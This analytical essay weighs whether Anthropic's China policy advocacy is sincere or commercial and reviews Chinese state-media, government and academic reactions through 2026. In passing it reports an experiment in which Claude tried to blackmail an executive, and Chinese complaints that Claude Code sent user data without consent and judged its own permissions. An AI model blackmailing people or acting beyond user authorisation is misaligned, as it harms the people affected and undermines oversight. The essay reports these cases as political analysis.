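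Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it. Dario Amodei replied at length a week after the attack, saying in a passage quoted by Newsio (2025) that Anthropic and the administration both wanted America to secure "its lead in AI development". This was a sensible thing to tell Washington, but he was answering a charge of self-interest by affirming his commitment to an American lead, which would be especially unwelcome to a worried reader in Beijing.

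Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after he had left office. On the same podcast, another investor, Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Baker's account is second-hand, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei thinks.

The fullest Chinese version of the commercial explanation appeared in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), two days after Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the state-run newspaper that Chinese open-weight models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and appeal to developers, and concluded that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei,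 suggested that if people come to believe AI will decide the fate of nations, they will see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises barriers to competitors and increases the company's valuation.

The valuation mattered because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. Nine days later it sent senators its letter accusing Alibaba of distillation, and Fortune linked the dispute to doubts that Anthropic could defend its competitive edge. The letter could have helped Anthropic by encouraging Washington to act against a competitor. But it seems a poor way to promote a share sale, because potential investors could learn from it that competitors could copy some of what they would be buying.

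Anthropic had already answered the charge of protectionism in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. More than 50 technology companies backed an open letter against broad limits on such models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter and OpenAI later backed it, but Anthropic did not. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this "has never been my goal". He opposed the ban because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be terrorists or criminals.

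By opposing the ban, Anthropic gave up less commercially than it might seem, because Amodei also asked Washington to keep chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation. If both measures worked, they would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors everywhere, whereas the ban would have affected them only in the United States.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", but he is a competitor, and he publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared. Better evidence comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so had no obvious wish to flatter them. Yet *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly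 believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The post is good evidence that the fear of AI is real, but it has no bearing on whether the fear of China is real.

### Five tests of motive

A company that wants to protect its profits is nearly as likely to make a statement about security as one that believes what it says, so the statement is weak evidence of either motive (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A company's behavior is more informative when security and profit would lead it to act differently. The table lists five ways to look for such cases.

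| Test | What sincerity predicts | What self-interest predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the position come before the interest? | The company took the position before it had much to gain | The position appeared with a new competitor or a lost market |
| Does the position cost money? | The company accepts losses it can't expect to recover | It accepts losses only as an investment |
| Does it hold when the interest changes? | The position stays the same | The position changes too |
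| Does it extend to rivals at home? | The company wants the same safety rules for all developers, including itself | It wants rules that mostly burden others |
| Do companies with opposite interests take opposite positions? | Only sometimes | Nearly always |

### Which came first

The timing of Anthropic's advocacy fits a security concern fairly well. DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition an urgent commercial problem in January 2025, but Amodei had already proposed denying chips to adversaries in October 2024. He also wrote in January that he had made the case for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier.

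The dates show that R1 did not cause Anthropic's position, but Anthropic could still have adopted it with future competition in mind. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's strongest AI laboratory for more than a year. Anyone who expected AI to become as valuable as Amodei did could also expect foreign companies to compete for the profits.

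OpenAI's Sam Altman raised concerns about China with American intelligence officials in 2017, long before any Chinese model threatened the company's sales, but he was also asking them for money, so OpenAI had a financial interest in the warning even then. Nvidia was selling chips to China before Washington restricted the sales, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes China as the world's largest chip market. Nvidia therefore had a commercial interest before it began campaigning against the controls, as one would expect if profit were its motive. But the timing would be the same for a company that sincerely thought the controls were a mistake, since it would have had no reason to say so earlier.

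### What the positions cost

Supporting chip controls costs Anthropic very little directly, because it doesn't sell chips. It does need a great many of them, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The controls could even make Anthropic's computing cheaper, since American developers might get the chips that Nvidia cannot send to China.

The revenue that Anthropic gave up by refusing Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of sincerity, though it was small relative to the company's total revenue. OpenAI gave up less, since it kept some Chinese-owned customers abroad. Nvidia hasn't had to give up revenue for its position and would make money if Washington adopted it. That doesn't prove Nvidia is insincere, because a chipmaker can honestly believe that chip exports are good for America.

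### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons became a problem in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

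Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, but Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work either.

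Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one of the designations unlawful. She held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

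The contract was worth only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The designation put much more at risk, including business with contractors and goodwill across the government, and Anthropic could have avoided it by changing two clauses. A company that cared only about money would probably have changed them. Anthropic may have hoped to please its staff and its other customers, some of whom may dislike military work, but it would have been taking a large risk for an uncertain benefit.

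The refusal is therefore the best evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts on conviction. But it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company can be principled about those while being opportunistic about its Chinese competitors. An official in Beijing should become somewhat more confident that Anthropic means what it says about China, though not as confident as if Anthropic had lost the contract over China policy.

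### When interests change

Anthropic kept up its campaign on China while it was fighting the US government. It published its 2028 paper during what Sherwood News called a possibly "existential legal battle". It was still asking for tighter export controls in July 2026, as Seth reported, a month after the Commerce Department's directive affected its own models. If Anthropic had supported export controls only for its own convenience, it might have become wary of them after suffering from them itself.

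But the June directive restricted models, so Anthropic still gained from controls that kept chips away from its competitors. A company out of favour in Washington also has a reason to prove its loyalty, and taking a hard line on China is one way to do it. Anthropic would face a harder test if Beijing offered it a large and profitable market, which has not happened.

OpenAI's record fits commercial flexibility better. In March 2025 it asked the US government to deny China access to "democratic AI systems", but by July 2026 it was serving the overseas subsidiaries of large Chinese companies. OpenAI might see no contradiction, since it still refused direct access from China. It also backed the letter against broad limits on open-weight models, even though Chinese developers use such models to compete with it. A company that only wanted to shut out Chinese competition would not have backed the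 letter, and neither would a company that thought every Chinese model was a grave danger.

Nvidia may soon face this test, because Beijing is holding back most H200 imports. If China stays closed to Nvidia even when Washington allows sales, the company will have less to gain from fighting US export controls. Continuing to fight them just as hard would be some evidence that it believes its argument about keeping the world on American technology.

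### Rivals at home

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which would cover OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek. In his September essay, he went further and proposed limits on how fast American companies, including Anthropic, could advance. Both proposals are what one would expect from someone who fears AI itself.

Sacks would probably reply that a rich company can afford tests that its smaller rivals can't. That objection is partly met by the fact that Amodei spoke well of proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The commercial reading has better support in the same essay, where Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside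 evaluators but would not slow down on its own. A month later Anthropic delayed its next training run, which was more than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect.

Chip controls can't apply to American rivals in the same way. Amodei's main fear about China is that an authoritarian government will use AI for military domination and repression, and someone who sincerely feared this would still want American companies to have chips. Treating American companies equally is therefore evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but only weak evidence of the company's motives on China.

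OpenAI asked for relief from state safety rules in 2025 but endorsed a slowdown in 2026, so its position on domestic rules has changed too much to support either explanation strongly. The test hardly applies to Nvidia, which doesn't develop frontier models that compete with Anthropic's, though it would sell more chips if AI development were faster. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against any slowdown in September 2026, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

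### Companies with opposite interests

The companies' positions mostly follow their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, opposes the controls, and Anthropic, which buys computing power, supports them. Nvidia and the leading AI developers also split over Amodei's proposed slowdown.

But companies with similar interests also disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same product to the same kinds of customer, yet only Anthropic refuses to serve any majority-Chinese-owned company, and only OpenAI backed the letter on open-weight models. Something other than their products must explain these differences, perhaps the beliefs of their leaders.

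People's beliefs and commercial interests also come to match before anyone lobbies. Someone who thought selling chips to China was dangerous would be unlikely to end up running Nvidia, and someone who thought AI was harmless would have had little reason to leave OpenAI to found Anthropic. The two companies' opposite positions are therefore weaker evidence of cynicism than they seem.

### Why motives are usually mixed

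Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. After the share sale, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders will therefore find it difficult to stop the founders from acting on a belief, whether it loses the company money or makes it money.

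The prospectus also mixes commercial and security motives when it discusses distillation. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic warned that copying its models this way could let competitors launch cheaper products and reproduce the models' abilities without their safeguards, and could raise national security concerns. All three could be true at once, but a reader who saw only the first or the last would think Anthropic was protecting either its profits or the country, depending on which one they saw.

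What a company emphasizes also depends on its audience, since investors want to hear about profits and senators about national security. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. When Tarun Chhabra testified for Anthropic in December 2025, he told senators that keeping America's lead would depend on energy, talent and computing power. He may well have been right, but every large AI developer wants more power stations and skilled immigrants, so the China argument supported things Anthropic needed anyway. OpenAI used the argument more extensively in its March 2025 submission, citing China in support of every proposal.

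An executive's beliefs about safety can also make profit seem like a duty. Amodei's stated strategy is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others copy it. If he is sincere, he thinks the world is safer when Anthropic does well. He could then ask for a policy that helps Anthropic and honestly call it a safety measure, and even he might not know how much commercial interest influenced him.

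### Whether sincerity would reassure Beijing

An official in Beijing might hope that the commercial explanation is true, although so far it has sounded like a criticism. A company that talks about the Chinese threat to sell its products might stop if the talk became unprofitable, whereas one that sincerely wants to keep China behind would not stop for that reason. If the company is sincere, its harshest statements are also a better guide to what it will do with more influence.

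Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official sees a 70 per cent chance that a self-interested company would drop its campaign against China for a good enough offer, and a 10 per cent chance that a sincere company would. The official also expects a self-interested company to keep a costly safety promise 20 per cent of the time, and a sincere company to do so 60 per cent of the time. If they think the company is equally likely to be either, there is a 40 per cent chance that it would drop its campaign and a 40 per cent chance that it keeps its promise. Now the company does something expensive, like refusing the Pentagon, and the official becomes 80 per cent sure that it is sincere. The chance that it keeps its promise rises to 52 per cent, but the chance that it would drop its campaign falls to 22 per cent. The same evidence could plausibly make the official believe Anthropic's safety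 disclosures more and also worry more about Anthropic, because the company is less likely to bargain over China.

Some Chinese readers seem to react this way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) writes that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain American executives, and often miss how strongly the executives believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee with a long career around AI that Amodei simply thought democracies should dominate the technology. The attendee was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang also writes that Chinese technologists who have concluded that some Americans really see themselves as fighting a new Cold War have been furious. This is one writer's impression, based partly on conversations and online comments, but it suggests that the commercial explanation can be more comfortable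 to believe.

Shultz, an American critic, has expressed a similar preference. When news reports said that Altman would attend a state dinner for Xi Jinping, Shultz was relieved that Altman, "the people-pleaser", was going instead of Amodei, who had just told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

A self-interested company is not always easier for Beijing to deal with, however. Beijing can offer Nvidia a large market, but it has little to offer Anthropic, which has already turned Chinese customers away and sells a kind of product that China blocks. A company that takes a friendly position for profit can also abandon it when the profit ends. If Huawei began to take Nvidia's customers in other countries, Nvidia might start citing security as a reason to restrict Chinese chips.

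Amodei seems sincere in believing both that AI is dangerous and that China must not lead in it, and only the second belief threatens Beijing. The first gives him a reason to want Chinese cooperation that he would lack if his motives were purely commercial. Some Western critics even saw his September essay as too favourable to Beijing, as in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In his July statement, Amodei wrote that safety testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He added that this might be possible because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in China's interest too. Beijing could gauge his commitment by proposing joint tests for that danger and seeing whether Anthropic argued for them in Washington as hard as it has argued for chip controls.

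## How the Chinese government and state media have responded

Chinese state media attacked Anthropic several times in 2026, and one influential account used the company to set terms for negotiations with Washington. Over the same months, Xi Jinping met President Trump three times, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A reader judging the effect of American companies' advocacy only from Chinese newspapers would have expected less cooperation than there was.

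### Which Chinese sources carry weight

The Communist Party controls all of China's main news outlets, but they do not have equal authority. In a Western headline about "China" rebuking someone, "China" could mean a ministry or a tabloid. The table ranks the sources that have responded to American AI companies from most to least authoritative.

| Source | Who runs it | What it is worth as evidence |
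| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign Ministry, Commerce Ministry | The government | States official policy, usually in cautious language |
| *People's Daily* commentaries | The Party's central leadership | A good guide to the agreed line |
| Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account | People affiliated with CCTV, the state broadcaster | Often hints at official thinking, but officials can disown it |
| *Science and Technology Daily* | The science ministry | Reflects the outlook of one part of the government |
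| *Global Times* | The *People's Daily* group | A nationalist tabloid that is often harsher than official policy |

The order is approximate, especially in the middle. Yuyuan Tantian ranks fairly high because the account often signals official policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials can use it to try out a position and drop it later without embarrassment.

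A source's rank shows how far its words commit the government, but not necessarily what officials think. A diplomat may privately agree with the *Global Times* and still give a bland answer at a press conference. It also matters whether officials were asked to comment. Both of the Foreign Ministry's answers about Amodei's September essay were replies to foreign news agencies, so they don't show that the ministry would have commented unprompted.

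### Criticism of the 2028 paper

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic preferred a future in which the American lead grows. *Science and Technology Daily* printed a reply on 30 May and put it online on 10 June. In the reply, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because Anthropic had released it during Trump's visit to Beijing. They thought a technology company had no business advising Washington on how to contain China. They also noted that Anthropic had advertised that spring for "geopolitical analysts" at up to $295,000 a year.

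The rest of the article gives a version of the commercial explanation. According to Science and Technology Daily, Anthropic wanted to make Chinese developers look dependent on American chips and models, to get Washington to hold back Anthropic's competitors, and to sell more abroad. The reporters cited a comparison in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. They advised Anthropic to cut its prices instead of hiring analysts.

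The article does not discuss safety, although the 2028 paper did, and it does not mention that Anthropic publishes safety test results. This suggests that advocacy could weaken reassurance without changing how people read system cards. If Chinese readers hear about Anthropic mainly when it asks for controls on China, many may never learn that the cards exist. But *Science and Technology Daily* might have ignored the cards anyway, since few general newspapers report on them.

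### "The American disease"

On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in the United States, Yuyuan Tantian posted a long attack on Anthropic, with a title Bloomberg translated as "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The anonymous writer begins with Amodei's hopes that AI will cure most diseases and end poverty, then asks how a company that believes it is saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026, English translation published by Sinocism).

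The most specific charges concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had publicly warned more than a month earlier that the tool could send users' location and identity information to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) adds complaints that developers had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In January a developer outside China found that Claude Code was contacting a website every few seconds. Others found that it sent Anthropic the names of websites before users had authorised a visit. The writer also objects to an automatic mode, on by default since 14 August, in which Claude Code judges for itself whether it may carry out an action.

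None of this uses Anthropic's safety disclosures against the company. The writer cites no system card, risk report or incident report and doesn't challenge any published test results. The writer also doesn't mention the experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive, which would have been easy to exploit. The closest the writer comes is citing Anthropic's product documentation, which describes an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions" that lets Claude Code act without asking. This is weak evidence that Anthropic overrides its users, and weaker grounds for complaint than the default setting, because users have to turn the option on and its name is a warning.

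A post this long and hostile would probably have used candid safety disclosures if they helped Chinese critics make their case. That it didn't is slight evidence against the worry that openness about dangerous behaviour will backfire in Beijing. The post also does not argue that Anthropic's lobbying makes its test results untrustworthy.

The writer attacks Anthropic's right to decide what "safe" means. In this account, the company first entered government through its safety expertise. After falling out with the Pentagon, it began trying to influence the rules, spending more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and giving $40 million to a group concerned with AI regulation. Its share sale would bring in more money for this. Anthropic is thus subject to regulation while helping to define which models are dangerous and when the government should keep them off the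 market. As evidence of the company's ambitions, the writer quotes *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei sets out a plan for a coalition of democracies.

Here the advocacy affects the safety work only indirectly, through the standards used to judge which test results are dangerous. Readers who believe a competitor wrote those standards to exclude them can accept every number in a system card and still reject its conclusion. Tarun Chhabra gave them some reason to believe this when he told senators that shared safety standards would lead allied markets to prefer American models.

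Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did not reassure one influential Chinese writer, who saw the dispute as a fight over who controls the model. Unlike the reporters at *Science and Technology Daily*, the writer thinks Anthropic sincerely believes it is right, and calls this lack of doubt the greatest danger.

### The two conditions

The post ends with two conditions for serious talks. Washington and Beijing must first distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, using a scientific definition both can accept. The writer cites Anthropic's different treatment of users in different regions as an example of competition disguised as security. The writer says capabilities that could do serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly restricted", but normal development and commercial use should be free from secret interference.

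The writer also argues that Washington must show that safety rules bind its own companies. The writer wants it to investigate them, publish how their "identification mechanisms" work and subject them to third-party audits. These mechanisms are apparently how Claude Code detects who and where its users are. The writer complains that the Trump administration shortened the period for government access to models before release from 90 days in a draft order to 30 days in the final one, and made participation voluntary.

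Neither condition explicitly requires Washington to lift chip controls or American companies to stop lobbying. More disclosure could partly meet both, which suggests that disclosure has some value even to a hostile Chinese writer. But the writer may have asked for audits because an American refusal would look bad.

Anthropic partly met the second condition two weeks later, when Amodei offered outside evaluators employee-like access. But METR examines the safety of models, while the post is mainly about user data, so a Chinese official could reasonably say that an American non-profit had audited something else. The US government gave no public sign of meeting either condition before the September summit, so Beijing evidently did not treat them as strict requirements.

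### The reaction to Amodei's essay

The *Global Times* published its commentary on 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay on pacing appeared. The *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the city's Party committee, reposted the Chinese text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), and Reuters described the commentary as an editorial. The *Global Times* agreed with Amodei that fast progress in AI had brought real dangers, including loss of control, and called them a problem for all humanity. But it objected that he wanted to "choke" China first to widen the American lead, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown.

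The commentary calls this plan a "Cold War playbook". *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a translation that calls the plan "hypocritical and short-sighted". The *Global Times* also argues that excluding such a large supplier of AI would make accidents and loss of control more likely everywhere.

Global Times needed little distortion to make the essay look hostile. Its news report the next day quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". But the commentary also claimed that he wanted to exclude China from global AI governance, although his essay called for cooperation with China. Its headline placed him in America's "tech right", an odd label given that the Pentagon had declared his company a supply chain risk.

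The Foreign Ministry was much more restrained. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) gives the full answer, which does not name Amodei or Anthropic. ABC News used the stronger English word "fearmongering".

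A day later Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate, and to say how it assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Guo replied that China had "noted" the recent remarks from the American AI industry. He added that faster progress made timely measures against loss of control more important, and pointed to the new version of its AI safety framework that China had issued the day before. He neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown. His only criticism was that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and he again called for the United Nations to take the lead.

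The same spokesperson gave a hostile answer to a question about the Chinese threat and a fairly constructive one to a question about biological weapons. The ministry may have softened its position overnight, but the different questions are probably enough to explain the different answers. Amodei's essay combined the dangers of AI with an American company's wish to stay ahead of China, but the answers suggest that Chinese officials can discuss the dangers on their own, at least when asked about them that way.

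The Commerce Ministry does not seem to have answered the essay, although some readers thought it had. Stan reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that America was pursuing technological hegemony. But Stan's source, a *Global Times* report, placed the ministry's remarks days before the essay. The ministry had been answering the US agencies' distillation advisory, as Xinhua reported at the time. Researchers measuring Chinese reactions to company advocacy should check what each statement was replying to, because a mistake like this creates false evidence of the effect they are looking for.

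### Talks in spite of the attacks

The Chinese government's decisions did not match the coverage in its newspapers. China and the United States held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and then let the dialogue lapse. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, they agreed to restart it. The Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That was five days after the 2028 paper appeared, so the paper did not stop Chinese officials from announcing the talks, though it may have annoyed them.

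On 1 June the *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between China and the US and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain". Tian (2026) considered the commentary one of Beijing's clearest statements so far on where AI fits into the relationship (*World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The commentary complained about "some people" in America with a zero-sum mentality, but its examples were investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing, which are all matters of government policy. Four days later the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not become "an arena of confrontation" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

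The attacks of August and September did not end the talks either. On 14 September, while the *Global Times* commentary was circulating, Reuters' sources still expected officials to discuss frontier AI risks mid-month. After the summit that followed, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

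Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the meeting (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

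These events are good evidence that hostile words from American companies do not prevent dialogue. They are weaker evidence that such words do no harm, because agreeing to talk requires very little trust, and a government may be more eager to talk to a rival it fears. The results so far are modest, and neither government has publicly committed to inspections or limits on training. Distrust of American companies might matter much more in negotiating such commitments, when Beijing would have to decide whether to rely on what the companies report.

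Company disclosures may have helped start the talks by alarming people. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an analysis written shortly before the May summit, suggests that Claude Mythos's hacking ability pushed Washington back towards negotiation. Outsiders knew about that ability largely because Anthropic had described it.

### Why the reactions are hard to interpret

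State media would probably attack an American company that called for controls on China whether or not the company had changed any official's mind. Such articles suit nationalist readers, promote Chinese models and give Beijing something to complain about before a negotiation. They also take little original work, because American critics supply much of the material. The *Global Times* report on Amodei's essay quoted the BBC and *The Atlantic* on people who suspected a marketing ploy. But some people in China outside the state press also distrust Anthropic. Zhang quotes a DeepSeek researcher who wrote on a personal blog that they especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

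An attack in the *Global Times* is weak evidence that an essay like Amodei's has badly damaged officials' trust. To use invented numbers, if the newspaper would attack such an essay 95 per cent of the time when it had badly damaged trust and 90 per cent of the time when it had not, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.06. A reader who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would raise their estimate of the chance of serious damage from 50 to 51 per cent. The survival of the talks is also weak evidence. If Beijing would cancel talks 20 per cent of the time when its trust had been badly damaged and 4 per cent of the time otherwise, the fact that it did not cancel would lower the same reader's estimate from 50 to about 45 per cent.

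US government actions make the Chinese response even harder to interpret. The distillation advisory came out on 8 September, the Commerce Ministry replied on the 9th, and Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th. Chinese anger in mid-September could have been a reaction to the advisory, the essay, or the export controls, which had been in place for almost four years.

Beijing was complaining about American restrictions before Anthropic began its campaign. At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, the Chinese side concentrated on criticising American measures against China's AI sector, according to Geopolitechs. Amodei first publicly proposed denying chips to adversaries five months later. In its analysis of the May 2026 summit, Fudan University described chips as the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity. It discussed Anthropic's 2028 paper as one example of pressure on Washington,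 alongside a White House memorandum and a bill in Congress. If Chinese readers see company papers and government measures as parts of one campaign, their effects will be hard to separate.

Official language has sometimes been harsher when the US government was the target. In April, after the White House accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property, Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and demanded an end to "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). His replies about Amodei in September were milder. This is consistent with the Chinese government caring more about US government actions than about companies' statements. But the difference may instead be due to the accusation itself, since the White House had accused China of wrongdoing while Amodei was mostly arguing about the future.

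Finally, officials' public statements may differ from what they believe. Anonymous sources familiar with Chinese officials' thinking told Bloomberg that the officials were increasingly anxious that someone could use Mythos against China. They also asked why Anthropic refused to let China use such models for normal purposes. The officials seem to believe what the company has published about its model's power, since they would not be so worried if they thought it was exaggerating for commercial reasons. They are troubled by who can use the model, and Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies probably matters more to that concern than its essays do.

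### Separating company words from government acts

Export controls alone cannot explain why Chinese sources single out Anthropic, because the same controls apply whichever American company is speaking. OpenAI also warned Washington about "autocratic" Chinese AI, but Yuyuan Tantian wrote its long attack about Anthropic. Something about the company must have contributed, possibly its advocacy or its ban on Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic was also more prominent. Yuyuan Tantian's writer noted that Claude models held the top three places on leading international rankings and that 39 per cent of the world's developers used Claude Code at work. A critic looking for a symbol of American AI could have chosen Anthropic for its prominence alone.

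Better evidence would come from cases where one possible cause changes and the others stay the same. The table gives four examples.

| Observation | If company advocacy matters | If only government acts matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company asks for tighter controls while Washington loosens them | Chinese criticism of the company increases | It stays the same or decreases |
| Chinese experts assess equally detailed safety reports from Anthropic and Google | They trust Anthropic's less | They trust both equally |
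| A company stops lobbying but the controls remain | Its safety reports gain credibility | Nothing changes |
| Chinese negotiators list their concerns in private | They mention companies' lobbying | They mention chips, investment and military use |

Something like the first case happened in December 2025, when Chhabra asked senators to keep H200-class chips out of China and Trump approved their sale six days later. A researcher could count how often Chinese outlets criticised Anthropic and the US government before the testimony, between the two events, and after the approval. Six days is a short period, so the method would work better with several such cases combined.

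Comparing Anthropic with Google would hold government policy constant, since both are American. Google's language on China is milder, but it also supplies some Chinese-owned companies in Singapore. If Chinese experts trusted Google's reports more, the reason could be its tone or its willingness to sell to such companies. Adding OpenAI would help separate the two, because its language is closer to Anthropic's and its sales policy is closer to Google's. Sales policy would be the more likely explanation if experts trusted OpenAI's reports about as much as Google's, and tone would be more likely if they trusted them about as much as Anthropic's.

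Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss the influence a company has on Beijing by persuading Washington to adopt a control, because Beijing would appear to be responding only to the US government. So far this is probably a small problem for Anthropic, which mostly failed to get the chip policy it wanted from the Trump administration.

The official dialogue could provide the most direct evidence. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the two countries could jointly test truly dangerous capabilities. If Beijing agreed to such tests with OpenAI or Google but refused to include Anthropic, the company's own behaviour would be the likely reason. If it refused all three until Washington relaxed the chip controls, Anthropic's advocacy would look much less important.

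## How Chinese researchers and policy analysts read the companies

Analysts at Chinese universities can explain their distrust of an American company at much greater length than a ministry spokesperson can. Those who wrote about Anthropic in 2026 mostly believed its reports of danger but doubted its motives for making them. They seldom cited its lobbying on chips as a reason for doubt. Some Chinese engineers, including one who had worked at Anthropic, objected more directly to how the company talks about China.

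### Fudan's report on the call for a pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which proposed that leading laboratories slow down together. Thirteen days later, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai responded in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. They argued that the proposal was part of a "safety narrative" that strengthened Anthropic's market position just as it prepared to sell shares.

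The Fudan researchers fitted several of Anthropic's disclosures into this narrative. Since August 2025 the company had regularly published reports on how people misuse Claude. The researchers thought these reports always led to the same conclusion, that the dangers were growing and Anthropic had much of what was needed to reduce them. They read the limited release of Mythos the same way. About 40 organisations had access at first, and about 150 from 2 June, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

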